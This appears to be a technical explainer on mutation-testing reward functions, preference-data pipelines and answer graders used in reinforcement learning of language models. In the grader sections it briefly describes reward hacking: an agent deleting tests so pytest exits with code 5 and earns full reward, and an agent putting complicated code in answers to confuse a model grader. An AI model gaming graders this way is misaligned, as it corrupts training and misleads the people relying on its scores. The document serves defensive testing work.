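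- **Each term normalised separately.** Liu and colleagues normalise every reward term within the group and apply the weights afterwards. An error inside a term, such as a format check that returns 10 instead of 1, disappears. An error in the weight itself remains.
- **The KL penalty inside the reward.** GRPO normally adds the KL penalty after computing the advantages, so the size of the reward doesn't affect the balance between them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalising changes what the method optimises. It also brings the scaling error back, because 10r − β·KL has the same advantages as r − (β/10)·KL.

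### What clipping does

Some programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which can hide a scaling error or make it worse. Suppose the range is −1 to 1. If a scaling error turns rewards of 0.3 and 0.8 into 3 and 8, both are clipped to 1, and the better response no longer scores higher. If every correct reward is 1 or −1, clipping restores the right values when the rewards are ten times too large, but not when they are ten times too small. Clipping to a symmetric range doesn't remove a sign error. With a range of 0 to 1, every negated reward, such as −0.8, becomes 0, so the model has no differences in reward to learn from.

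GRPO and the older method PPO clip the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy generated it. With a limit of 20%, a batch stops promoting a token once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was at generation. This limits how fast a wrong reward can do damage but doesn't correct the direction of the updates. It can also partly contain a reward that is too large, but only when the code makes several updates from one batch. Hugging Face notes that TRL makes one update per batch by default, in which case clipping has no effect.

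### The same best policy can still mean a different result

These arguments about the best policy hold only if training reaches it, but real runs stop early and may settle on a worse policy. In the direction test described earlier, one step of gradient ascent on rewards of 1 and −1 moved the better response's probability from 0.5 to 0.62. With rewards ten times larger, the same step moves it to 0.993, and with rewards ten times smaller, to 0.51. All three rewards have the same best policy in plain reinforcement learning, but the large one may make training unstable, and with the small one training may end before the model has learned much. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that reward scaling strongly affects training. Some optimisers, such as Adam, adjust their steps to the size of recent gradients and would offset part of a scaling error.

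The negated shaping term can similarly slow learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with estimates of future reward based on Φ. With −Φ, the agent starts with low estimates for the states near the goal and has to unlearn them. Ng and colleagues found that good potentials can greatly shorten learning, so a long delay could determine whether a run succeeds within its budget.

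Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the order of all policies may be prudent, because a learning algorithm may not find the best policy. Suppose three policies have returns of 10, 9 and 1, and a mutant changes these to 10, 1 and 9. The best policy is the same, but a run that finds only the second-best policy under the mutant ends with the one that was originally worst. Positive scaling and correct shaping pass this stricter test because they change every policy's expected return by the same factor and the same amount, respectively.

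Even a sound argument about optimal policies can fail to predict how a training run turns out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares lowering β with periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy. In theory, resetting it k times is equivalent to dividing β by k. In the experiments, the two methods reached similar reward model scores, but resetting the reference gave significantly better results on the true reward.

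The strongest proof that a surviving mutant is harmless is therefore that it leaves the updates unchanged, not just the best policy. Under ordinary GRPO, a reward ten times too large produces the same advantages at every step, so two runs with the same random seed should match almost exactly. They can differ slightly because many programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In plain reinforcement learning, the same error preserves the best policy but changes the updates.

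### A decision for each survivor

The table is a starting point for judging mutants that change the whole reward or one of its terms. Its last column assumes ordinary GRPO, with one reward per response and a separate KL penalty.

| Change | Plain reinforcement learning | With a KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by a positive number | Same best policy | Same as changing β | Same updates |
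| Constant added per response or episode | Same best policy | Same best policy | Same updates |
| Constant added per step or token | Harmless only if length is fixed | Harmless only if length is fixed | Harmless only if length is fixed |
| Correct potential-based shaping | Same best policy | Same best policy | Same updates if undiscounted |
| Whole reward negated | Inverted | Inverted | Inverted |
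| One term's sign or weight changed | Usually different | Usually different | Usually different |

For each surviving mutant, the engineer first tries to prove that the change is harmless for the optimiser and settings of the planned run. A quick check is to run the original and the mutant on a few hundred stored groups of responses and compare the advantages. If these differ by more than rounding error, the updates differ too, so the change is not harmless. If they match, the mutant may still be harmful on inputs that the sample lacks, so the engineer also needs a short algebraic argument, such as "the factor of ten cancels in the division". Once that argument is written down, the mutant counts as equivalent and is excluded from the mutation score.

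If the proof fails, the engineer writes a test using the inputs on which the comparison found that the two functions disagree. The designers decide which response should rank higher. The engineer also runs the new test on the original code, in case the original is the faulty version.

Sometimes the designers have no preference between the original and the mutant, or the difference is too small to justify a test. The team can then accept the survivor, but it should record the exact change, the reason for accepting it and the settings the reason depends on. An accepted mutant still counts as a survivor in the mutation score because it is not equivalent to the original.

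Suppose a team trains with GRPO on the question-answering reward from the previous section, c − 0.2v − 0.001·max(0, n − 500), and its exact-value tests allow an error of 0.01. Three survivors might get three different decisions:

- In `advantage(r)`, `r` becomes `10 * r`. The factor cancels, so the mutant is equivalent as long as the code divides by the group's standard deviation.
- The format weight of 0.2 becomes 0.02. The advantages change in groups that mix right and wrong answers, so the team needs a test. The designers decide how many extra tokens a clean format is worth, as in the 600-token comparison described earlier.
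- `max(0, n - 500)` becomes `max(1, n - 500)`. Every answer of up to 500 tokens now loses 0.001 points. The mutant never ranks a longer answer above a shorter one that is otherwise the same, though it does create a tie between 500 and 501 tokens. The team accepts it and records why.

The first decision depends on a setting that anyone can change in one line. If a colleague later sets `scale_rewards=False`, the previously harmless mutant will make updates ten times too large, even though the reward code hasn't changed. The team can guard against this with a test that fails when the setting changes, so the engineer knows to recheck every verdict that relied on it.

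## Planting swaps in preference data

A reward model trained on human choices learns which responses to score higher from preference pairs, not from a reward formula whose sign could be flipped. The code that handles each pair, from the person's choice to the loss function, can reverse the pair at several points. An engineer can plant a swap at each point and see whether any test fails.

### Where a pair can lose its order

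A pair starts on a labelling screen. The screen often shows the two responses in random order, so that people who tend to click on the left don't favour either one. The program then has to work out which response the click refers to. If `flipped` records that the second response was on the left, one line is enough:

```
first_won = (click == "left") != flipped
```

If the programmer leaves `!= flipped` out of this line, the label is wrong whenever the screen swaps the sides. This happens half the time, so the labels are no better than random. If the programmer types `== flipped` instead of `!= flipped`, every label is wrong.

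Labellers may not notice a swap, even if the screen shows them the wrong response as their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. After four of each person's choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they had to justify it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. The page showed one response at a time, so people might notice more swaps on a screen that keeps both in view.

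Other datasets store a rating, and programmers have to know which end of the scale favours which response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 human-labelled samples, rated from −3 to 3. NVIDIA, which published the dataset, explains that −3 means the first response is much better. Anyone who assumes that a high number favours the first response will invert the data. A single comparison in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* sets the order, making the first response the chosen one if the rating is below 0. Labels of 0 and 1 are just as easy to misread. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) uses 0 to mean that the first of two behaviours is better and 1 to mean that the second is, but a programmer could take 1 to mean "the first one won".

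Labels may also be in a separate file from the responses, so a program has to join the two. If one file has an extra line, every label after it moves to a neighbouring pair. This adds noise to the labels more than it inverts them. A label from the wrong row is right half the time if half the labels favour the first response, and 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if 70% do.

Training libraries usually expect columns named "chosen" and "rejected". Hugging Face shows users how to write a short function that renames their columns. PyTorch's *preference datasets*, a guide to one of its training libraries, describes a configuration file setting, `column_map`, that does the same job. The calling code can also pass the two scores to the loss function in the wrong order.

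### A mutant for each place

The table lists a mutant for each of these faults, and one that affects only part of the data.

| Planted fault | Example of the change | Labels that end up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Display order ignored | Delete `!= flipped` | About half |
| Display order reversed | `!= flipped` to `== flipped` | All |
| Rating scale reversed | `overall_preference < 0` to `> 0` | All except ties |
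| Labels misaligned | Join each pair to the next row's label | About half, if neither side wins more often |
| Columns exchanged | Swap the two names in `column_map` | All |
| Scores exchanged | `loss(chosen, rejected)` to `loss(rejected, chosen)` | None in the data, but the effect is the same as all |
| One slice inverted | Exchange the responses only if the domain is multilingual | All in that slice |

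HelpSteer3 shows how the last fault could arise. According to NVIDIA, one company, Scale AI, labelled the general, science and programming samples, and another, Translated, labelled the multilingual ones. If two suppliers delivered ratings on opposite scales, a programmer would have to reverse one of them. Forgetting to do so would invert every multilingual pair and leave the rest intact. (Nothing suggests that this happened to HelpSteer3.)

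Researchers have planted wrong labels in training data before. *DeepMutation* (2018) includes a "Label Error" operator. *DeepMetis* (2021) describes a similar operator from the tool DeepCrime, which lets the user set the label to change and the percentage of the data to alter. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that such mutants require retraining the model. The mutants in the table take far less compute to test, because a test can inspect the pipeline's output before anyone trains on it. They also change code or settings, which avoids most of the dispute over whether altering data counts as mutation testing.

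The test needs a few records whose right order somebody already knows:

```
for record, better in zip(KNOWN_RECORDS, KNOWN_BETTER):
    assert pipeline(KNOWN_RECORDS)[record.id]["chosen"] == better
```

Mutants survive when the records are poorly chosen. If the screen never exchanged the sides, deleting `!= flipped` makes no difference. If the first response is better in every record, misaligned labels go undetected because each pair still receives the correct value. About ten records would kill every mutant in the table except the exchanged scores, provided that they are in an irregular order, half have their sides exchanged, and every source and language appears at least once. The scores are exchanged after the pipeline's output, where the direction test described earlier can catch the fault.

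The records should also enter the pipeline as early as possible. An engineer might type a rating of −3 into a test record, wrongly believing that it favours the second response. If the loader's author made the same mistake, the test will still pass. It is safer to open the real labelling screen, click on the obviously better response in each pair, and let the clicks go through the whole pipeline.

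### Negating the loss is not the same as swapping the labels

Both of these mutants train a reward model in the wrong direction, and it is tempting to plant one and skip the other. But they push with different force. Let f be the reward gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, swap some pairs deliberately to reduce a reward model's biases, and they work out what a swap does to the gradient:

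gradient after swapping = −eᶠ × original gradient

The original loss, −log σ(f), has a slope of −σ(−f) with respect to the gap f. The swapped loss, −log σ(−f), has a slope of σ(f), which is −eᶠ times the original. A swap therefore reverses the slope's sign and multiplies its size by eᶠ, while negating the loss only reverses the sign, as the table shows.

| Reward gap f | Correct loss | Loss negated | Labels swapped |
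|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | −0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

At a gap of 2, the swapped gradient is about 7.4 times as large as the negated one. The two are equal at a gap of 0, which is roughly where an untrained reward model starts, so a test of one training step may not distinguish them.

Swapped labels and a negated loss start to behave differently as training continues. With swapped labels, the slope shrinks as the model learns the wrong order, and the run settles like a normal one. With a negated loss, the slope grows towards 1 and the loss falls without limit, reaching about −10 at a gap of −10. The swap is the more important mutant to kill because its log looks normal, while the negated loss is visible there.

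The difference is even larger if the fault affects a random share ε of the pairs. Negating the loss for those pairs makes the average loss (1 − ε)L − εL = (1 − 2ε)L, where L is the correct average. If ε is less than a half, the same model still minimizes the loss, and the gradient is only weaker. Swapping the labels for those pairs instead changes which model minimizes the loss.

### How much swapping a reward model hides

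Suppose people prefer the first response to the second with probability p, and a fault flips each label with probability ε. The data then favour the first response with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this formula for noisy preferences, and *ROPO* (2024) proves that the best DPO model reproduces it when ε is below 0.5. The table applies the formula to a pair with p = 0.8. The last row is the reward gap a Bradley–Terry model needs to match each probability.

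| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the data | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Reward gap | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0 | −1.39 |

The score gap between the better and worse responses shrinks as soon as any labels are flipped, but its sign doesn't change until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on the sign, because it measures how often the better response gets the higher score. An ideal model would therefore keep its full accuracy with 10% or even 30% of the labels flipped.

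Wu tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs about helpful and harmless answers. Wu randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu then tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs, with their labels unchanged. From a curve fitted to the results, Wu estimated that DeBERTa's average reward gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. Accuracy fell much more slowly. DeBERTa's dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% swapped, it dropped by 17.4 points, to chance.

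The formula explains this pattern but not the exact figures. With a perfect fit, the average gap would halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, if not sooner, so Gemma's 32.6% must partly reflect how the model was trained, such as the single pass over the data. The formula also predicts no loss of accuracy when fewer than 50% are flipped. The small losses probably arise because a finite dataset holds less information when some labels are flipped.

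A shrinking gap is hard to use as a warning because a team with one faulty dataset doesn't know how large the gap should be. Statistical tests detected 10% of swapped labels in Wu's experiment, but they compared the model with others trained on clean data.

Wu also used each DeBERTa or Gemma model as a developer might, to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The winning scores rose with the number of responses at every level of swapping, even 50%. But the model trained on unswapped labels scored the responses picked after 50% swapping no higher than random ones. The 50% model's scores depended partly on length and tended to be higher for longer responses.

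The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps almost destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. A real bug rarely affects pairs at random, so the percentage of pairs it swaps is a poor guide to the harm on its own.

Wu did not test swap rates above 50%. A reversed rating scale swaps 100% of the pairs, so the formula gives 1 − p, a confident preference for the worse response.

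### Why held-out pairs cannot reveal a full inversion

The fault Wu planted did not affect the test labels. But a team's held-out pairs usually go through the same pipeline as its training pairs, so a full inversion flips both and leaves the measured accuracy unchanged. The table adds partial faults, for a model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly when its training labels are correct. It assumes that the flips are random and that the model has enough data to keep that accuracy until half the labels are wrong.

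| Share of labels flipped | Accuracy against the true order | Accuracy against the pipeline's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 70% | 66% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 90% | 30% | 66% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% |

The last column is symmetrical, so 58% and 66% are as ambiguous as 70%. Having two people label every pair doesn't help either, because the pipeline reverses both labels, and the labels agree as often as before.

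### Pairs with known answers

A known-answer pair is a preference pair whose correct order is known independently of the pipeline. It might contain a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, or a program that passes its tests and one that fails. RM-Bench, a public benchmark for reward models, has 529 maths prompts and 228 programming prompts with machine-checked answers. An engineer can train a small reward model on the pipeline's output and count how many known-answer pairs it ranks correctly.

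Twenty pairs are enough to expose a full inversion if a sound model gets 70% of them right and an inverted one gets 30%. If the engineer requires at least 11 correct, the binomial distribution gives the sound model about a 95% chance of passing and the inverted one about 2%.

Those figures depend on choosing suitable pairs. RM-Bench includes short, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions of each answer, with formatting such as headings and lists. The ordinary reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained was right 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 42.4% of the time when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. With pairs of the second kind, a model with no inversion would pass the 11-of-20 test only 18% of the time.

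Pairs in which the better answer is also longer have the opposite problem. The model was right on 87.6% of them, but a model that had learned only to prefer longer answers might do as well. Wu's model learned only that preference from labels assigned by coin toss. The two answers in each pair should therefore match in style.

The usefulness of matched pairs for detecting an inverted model also depends on their subject. In one training run, the same kind of model scored 98.7% on pairs where it should prefer a refusal of a harmful request, but only 51.8% on programming pairs. An inverted model would score about 48% on the programming pairs, so they are useless for detecting an inversion. Five of the refusal pairs would show almost conclusively whether the preferences were inverted, though only for the safety data. Before relying on any pairs, the engineer should try them on a reward model known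 to be sound.

### Finding an inverted slice

A test of 20 mixed pairs will usually miss a fault that inverts the preferences in a single language. If that language makes up a tenth of the known-answer pairs, the model's expected accuracy falls only from 70% to 66%, and it still passes the 11-of-20 test about 90% of the time.

Drawing more pairs at random helps only up to a point. The chance that n random pairs include at least one from a slice that makes up a share s of the data is

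1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The chance that a random sample includes at least one pair from the slice reaches 95% with 29 pairs if the slice is 10% of the data, and with 299 pairs if it is 1%. One pair from the slice is enough when the test checks the pipeline's output, because the order there is either right or wrong. But if the test uses a trained model that already misranks 30% of sound pairs, one more mistake among 29 couldn't be distinguished from its usual errors.

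Testing every source and language separately takes fewer resources, but with four slices and 20 pairs for each, the 11-of-20 rule would wrongly fail at least one sound slice 18% of the time. With 50 pairs for each and a pass mark of 26, that chance falls to about 1%, and an inverted slice passes about one time in a thousand.

An outside reward model can check preference data without any training. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used one to score the pairs in five open datasets. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement of 75% is therefore unremarkable, but swapping every pair would lower it to about 25%.

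If a tenth of the data were inverted, overall agreement would drop from 75% to 70%, which is still in the normal range, so the engineer again has to look at each slice. Low agreement in one language could also mean that the outside model is bad at that language. An outside model trained on the same faulty data could also share the fault. A person who reads the language should look at some of the pairs before anyone reverses them.

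### Bugs and ordinary disagreement

Many labels in a sound preference dataset are wrong or debatable. Rajaram and colleagues cite labeller disagreement of about 25% and realistic error rates of 5–38%. Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. A 20% error rate therefore doesn't prove that the code has a bug.

Checking which labels are wrong can help distinguish a coding error from human disagreement. People tend to disagree about close calls, but a reversed comparison also flips pairs on which everybody would agree. An engineer can sort each slice by how clear the choice is and read the clearest pairs. If several in a row have gibberish marked as better than a correct answer, the cause is more likely to be the code than the annotators.

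Close calls cannot settle the question. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how well anyone could tell a flipped label from a sound one, given a single label and the true reward gap d. If the two are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible guess is wrong with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|)

For a gap of 0.5 this is 38%, not much better than tossing a coin. For a gap of 4 it is 2%.

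### What noise-robust losses can repair

Several training methods try to tolerate wrong labels instead of finding them. Chowdhury and colleagues correct the DPO loss for a flip rate ε, using the loss L for the pair as labelled and L′ for the same pair with its labels swapped:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε)

Take a gap of 2 in favour of the better response and a flip rate of 20%. If the label is right, L is 0.13 and L′ is 2.13, and the corrected loss is −0.54. If the label is flipped, the two values change places and the corrected loss is 2.79. Averaged over 80% right labels and 20% flipped ones, this comes to 0.13, exactly the loss on a clean label. (A negative loss is normal with this method, so an alarm that looks for one would have to be switched off.)

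The correction requires random flips and a known flip rate below 50%. At 50% its denominator is zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no learning is possible. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out pairs. If the whole dataset is inverted, the held-out pairs are inverted too, so a rate near zero would look best and the correction would do almost nothing.

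Inverted labels in one language are a different problem, because the flips follow a pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate flip probability for each pair. If it exceeds one half, their method trains on the pair in reverse, which could in principle repair an inverted slice. They flipped 40% of UltraFeedback's labels in a pattern and trained a one-billion-parameter model. Their method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for the fixed-rate correction. However, the planted pattern depended on the kinds of features the method was designed around: length, how predictable the text is and the reward gap. These features don't include source or language, which an engineer would have to add to catch a supplier's reversed scale.

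Luo and colleagues instead give every pair a weight and lower it when the model strongly contradicts the label. They flipped 10–30% of the labels at random and compared the resulting models with one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. A judge model preferred their method's answers to the clean-label model's 53–55% of the time. When ordinary DPO was trained on the flipped labels, its win rate fell from 46% to 35% as the flip rate rose. However, the weights identified only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at least half of the pairs they flagged had correct labels.

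The method must also assume that most labels are right. Luo and colleagues show that reversing every label and every weight leaves the likelihood unchanged, so no one can detect a full inversion from the data alone. They add that even a minority of flipped labels can mislead the method if the flips depend on the content of the pairs, as they would if the labels for one language were inverted.

A robust loss can hide such a bug. If the training code discounts most of the Spanish pairs as noise, the overall results may look fine while the model learns little from Spanish speakers. The team should run the known-answer tests first, on the pipeline's output and with the ordinary loss, and use a robust loss only for the disagreement that remains. If most of the pairs to which the robust loss gives low weights come from one supplier, an engineer should reread the code that imports that supplier's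 files.

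## Testing graders that check answers by program

A grader that compares an answer with a key, or runs a program against tests, needs no preference data, so there are no chosen and rejected responses to swap. It can still reward wrong answers. The mistake is often in the last few lines, where the code turns a test result into a 1 or a 0.

### How a grader comes to reward wrong answers

In Harbor, a framework for running AI agents on computer tasks, each task has a script that writes the reward to a file. A shortened version looks like this:

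```
pytest /tests/test.py
if [ $? -eq 0 ]; then echo 1; else echo 0; fi > reward.txt
```

In a shell script, `$?` is the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. The testing tool pytest returns 0 if every test passes, so typing `-ne` (not equal) instead of `-eq` (equal) when comparing it with 0 inverts the reward. This mistake is even easier to make in Python, where 0 counts as false. The line `1 if result.returncode else 0` gives 1 to failures, although it reads like "1 if it worked".

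A programmer might instead check for failure, giving a reward of 0 if the exit code is 1 and a reward of 1 otherwise. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, code 1 means that some tests failed, 3 means an internal error, and 5 means that pytest found no tests. An agent that deleted the tests from the file would produce code 5 and earn full reward.

The maths grader in Open R1, Hugging Face's open project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, originally gave every answer a 1 if it could not read the answer key. Accuracy could therefore look high because the grader had failed to read the keys. Lynnzake (2025), in *Fail to parse gold solution*, reported repeated failure messages and quoted a code comment saying the 1 was there "to skip this example". The grader expected keys in the typesetting language LaTeX and could not read a plain "6". lewtun (2025), in *Fix accuracy reward for math*,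 made plain numbers readable and replaced the 1 with an empty value that leaves the example out of the loss.

Under ordinary GRPO, the reward of 1 has roughly the effect described in the comment, because a group with equal rewards produces no update unless another reward term, such as format, varies. But the logged accuracy is still wrong.

An error caused by the answer does more harm, because it affects only some of the answers to a prompt. Suppose a grader catches every exception and returns 1, and a group contains a right answer, two wrong ones and one so garbled that it raises an exception. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the update reinforces the garbled answer as strongly as the right one. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* avoids this by returning an error status instead of a verdict when it cannot read the key or the answer.

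Comparisons can also have the wrong strictness. A grader with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts an answer x for a key k if

|x − k| / |k| ≤ 10⁻⁴

For an answer that is one too high, the left side is 1/k, so the grader rejects 101 for 100 but accepts 10,001 for 10,000. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four maths graders and found this fault in one. That grader rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. The average, 16% of 1,287 answers, does not show this threshold.

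### When errors add up to an inversion

Most of these faults accept some wrong answers without rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use one number to describe the balance:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. If the errors are random, training still moves in the right direction when J is positive, though more slowly. When J is zero, training has nothing to learn from, and when J is negative, it favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi review experiments on code generation that are consistent with this. The table gives J for some invented graders.

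| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Counts crashes as passes, and a fifth of wrong answers crash it | 20% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Always returns 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Too loose with wrong answers and too strict with right ones | 60% | 50% | −0.1 |
| Reads the exit code backwards | 100% | 100% | −1 |

J can change during training. If garbled answers crash the grader and earn a 1, the model will produce more of them, and the 20% in the second row will rise. In one experiment in the survey, researchers planted a fault that made the grader accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this grader had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct grader.

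### Planting faults in the grader

Mutating the grader shows whether the grader's own tests are good enough. Here is a simplified version of an example from NVIDIA for multiple-choice questions:

```
choice = extract_choice(response)    # a letter from A to D, or None
reward = 1.0 if choice is not None and choice == key else 0.0
```

Suppose the key is B. The table shows three tests and what each mutant returns.

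| Change to the grader | "Answer: B" should score 1 | "Answer: C" should score 0 | No answer should score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1, passes | 0, passes | 0, passes |
| `==` to `!=` | 0, fails | 1, fails | 0, passes |
| `and` to `or` | 1, passes | 1, fails | 0, passes |
| Final `0.0` to `1.0` | 1, passes | 1, fails | 1, fails |
| `is not None and` to `is None or` | 1, passes | 0, passes | 1, fails |
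| Delete `choice is not None and` | 1, passes | 0, passes | 0, passes |

The mutant in the bottom row is equivalent, because the key is always a letter and a missing choice can never equal it.

Some task collections test the grader only with a correct solution. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes the optional reference solution in a Harbor task as a sanity check. Running a correct solution kills the reversed comparison, but three harmful mutants in the table survive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests in its guide for task developers that tests can also submit partial or incorrect solutions and check the score. The Open R1 fix came with a test that gives the grader a wrong answer without LaTeX. This test fails on the old code.

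The fix also corrected the order of two arguments, the key and the answer, in a call to the comparison function. A mutant that swaps them would probably survive any test that uses plain numbers, because comparing 6 with 6 gives the same result in either order. To kill it, the engineer needs to test an answer for which the order changes the result.

### Planting faults in a correct answer

Mutating a correct answer tests the grader itself. Suppose a model has to write a function that checks whether three whole numbers are in strictly increasing order:

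```
def increasing(a, b, c):
    return a < b and b < c
```

The grader compares the model's function with this reference on 100 random triplets. An engineer changes the first `<` to `<=` and submits the result as an answer. The changed function is wrong for inputs such as 5, 5, 7, so it should score 0. But if the grader draws numbers from 1 to 1,000, only about one triplet in 2,000 has a tie that exposes the error, and the wrong function gets full reward about 95% of the time. With numbers from 1 to 10, the grader catches it about 99% of the time. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* describes a teaching tool that uses mutants like this to check its own graders.

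A surviving answer is a more direct warning than a surviving mutant of the grader because, unless the change is harmless, the answer is wrong and would earn full reward in training. The NVIDIA example has this weakness because its code takes the first "Answer:" in the text. If the key is B, it accepts "Answer: B. On reflection, Answer: C".

The engineer also has to require a score of 1 for the original answer and 0 for each faulty one. Checking only that the scores differ would miss a completely inverted grader, which gives the correct answer 0 and every faulty one 1.

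### Wrong answers that graders accepted

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested the official check for KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write programs for graphics processors. Some developers also use such checks as training rewards. The team applied 124 mutation rules to correct programs for 188 problems, making 10,303 faulty copies. They counted only the 7,384 copies for which they had a valid input that exposed the fault. The official check, which runs each program on five random inputs, missed 1,248 of these copies, or 16.9%.

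The check missed 6% of sign errors (75 of 1,173), which a rule introduced by changing a plus to a minus in the answer. It missed 23% of faults at the edges of the data, such as skipping the last items, and 79% of faults that reduced numerical precision.

The fixed tolerance explains some of the misses. The check accepts an error of 0.01 even where the correct output is much smaller. In one problem, the correct output is 393,216 positive numbers that add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. A program that returns only zeros passes. By the same arithmetic, a program that returns every number with the wrong sign would also pass.

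Which faults a grader catches also depends on the test inputs. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so drawing more of them cannot expose a program that mishandles negative numbers. Du and colleagues chose two inputs for each problem and caught 98% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults that they had not used to choose the inputs. Harsher inputs can cause a grader to reject correct programs. An alternative method that tried very large numbers did this 107 times, because rounding made the programs' outputs differ from the reference.

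In longer tasks, an agent can do everything it was asked and also change something else. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs in two benchmarks, one that simulates everyday apps and one in which agents fill in business forms. A separate check confirmed what each edited run had changed. The table shows the results.

| Edit to a correct run | Benchmark | Runs graded | Confirmed wrong runs that passed |
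|---|---|---|---|
| Leave work out or enter a wrong value | AppWorld | 168 | 0 |
| Leave work out or enter a wrong value | WorkArena | 93 | 0 |
| Repeat the last action that changes data | AppWorld | 48 | 6 |
| Fill in an extra field | WorkArena | 36 | 36 |

In one AppWorld task, an agent should send three payment requests to colleagues. The grader matches each request to a colleague but doesn't count the requests, so a run that sends a fourth, duplicate request passes. With a count added, the tests for this task and a similar one rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs.

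A WorkArena script sets a flag when an agent changes an extra field. The script stores the flag in the web page, and submitting the form usually erases it by loading a new page. The 36 runs passed when the grader checked them once, after submission. Checking after every field caught some extra entries, but not one in a text field that the agent filled in last.

Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders' code, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often these graders fail. But an engineer who planted only omissions and wrong values would have found no fault in either grader.

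In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote a strict grader and a deliberately buggy one for each of three tasks, then ran both on the same generated answers to find wrong answers that would expose the bugs. The bugs included accepting the first number anywhere in a response and accepting a program because it printed the expected text.

| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the buggy grader | Accepted by the strict grader |
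|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Requests to use a software tool | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Short Python programs | 100 | 56% | 0% |

The figures are averages over ten runs. They show which repairs matter, but not how common the planted faults are in practice, because Ray designed the wrong answers around them. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong arithmetic answers accepted from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. For the Python programs, ignoring printed text cut the share from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests cut it to zero.

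Mutation testing shows only whether a grader rejects the kinds of wrong answer that testers planted. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a grader rejected all 28,808 invalid mutations of correct outputs, but in a separate audit it accepted 3 of 800 wrong outputs. *Gaia2* (2026) also describes testing a grader with altered versions of correct actions. During training with an early version of that grader, an agent learned to put complicated code in its answers, which confused the language model that did part of the grading.

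### Right answers that graders rejected

A grader that rejects everything will reject every wrong answer. Ray ran an existing tool, jsonschema, on 80 wrong tool requests, and it accepted none because it failed to read any of them. The set contained no right answers, so a grader that always returned 0 would have done just as well.

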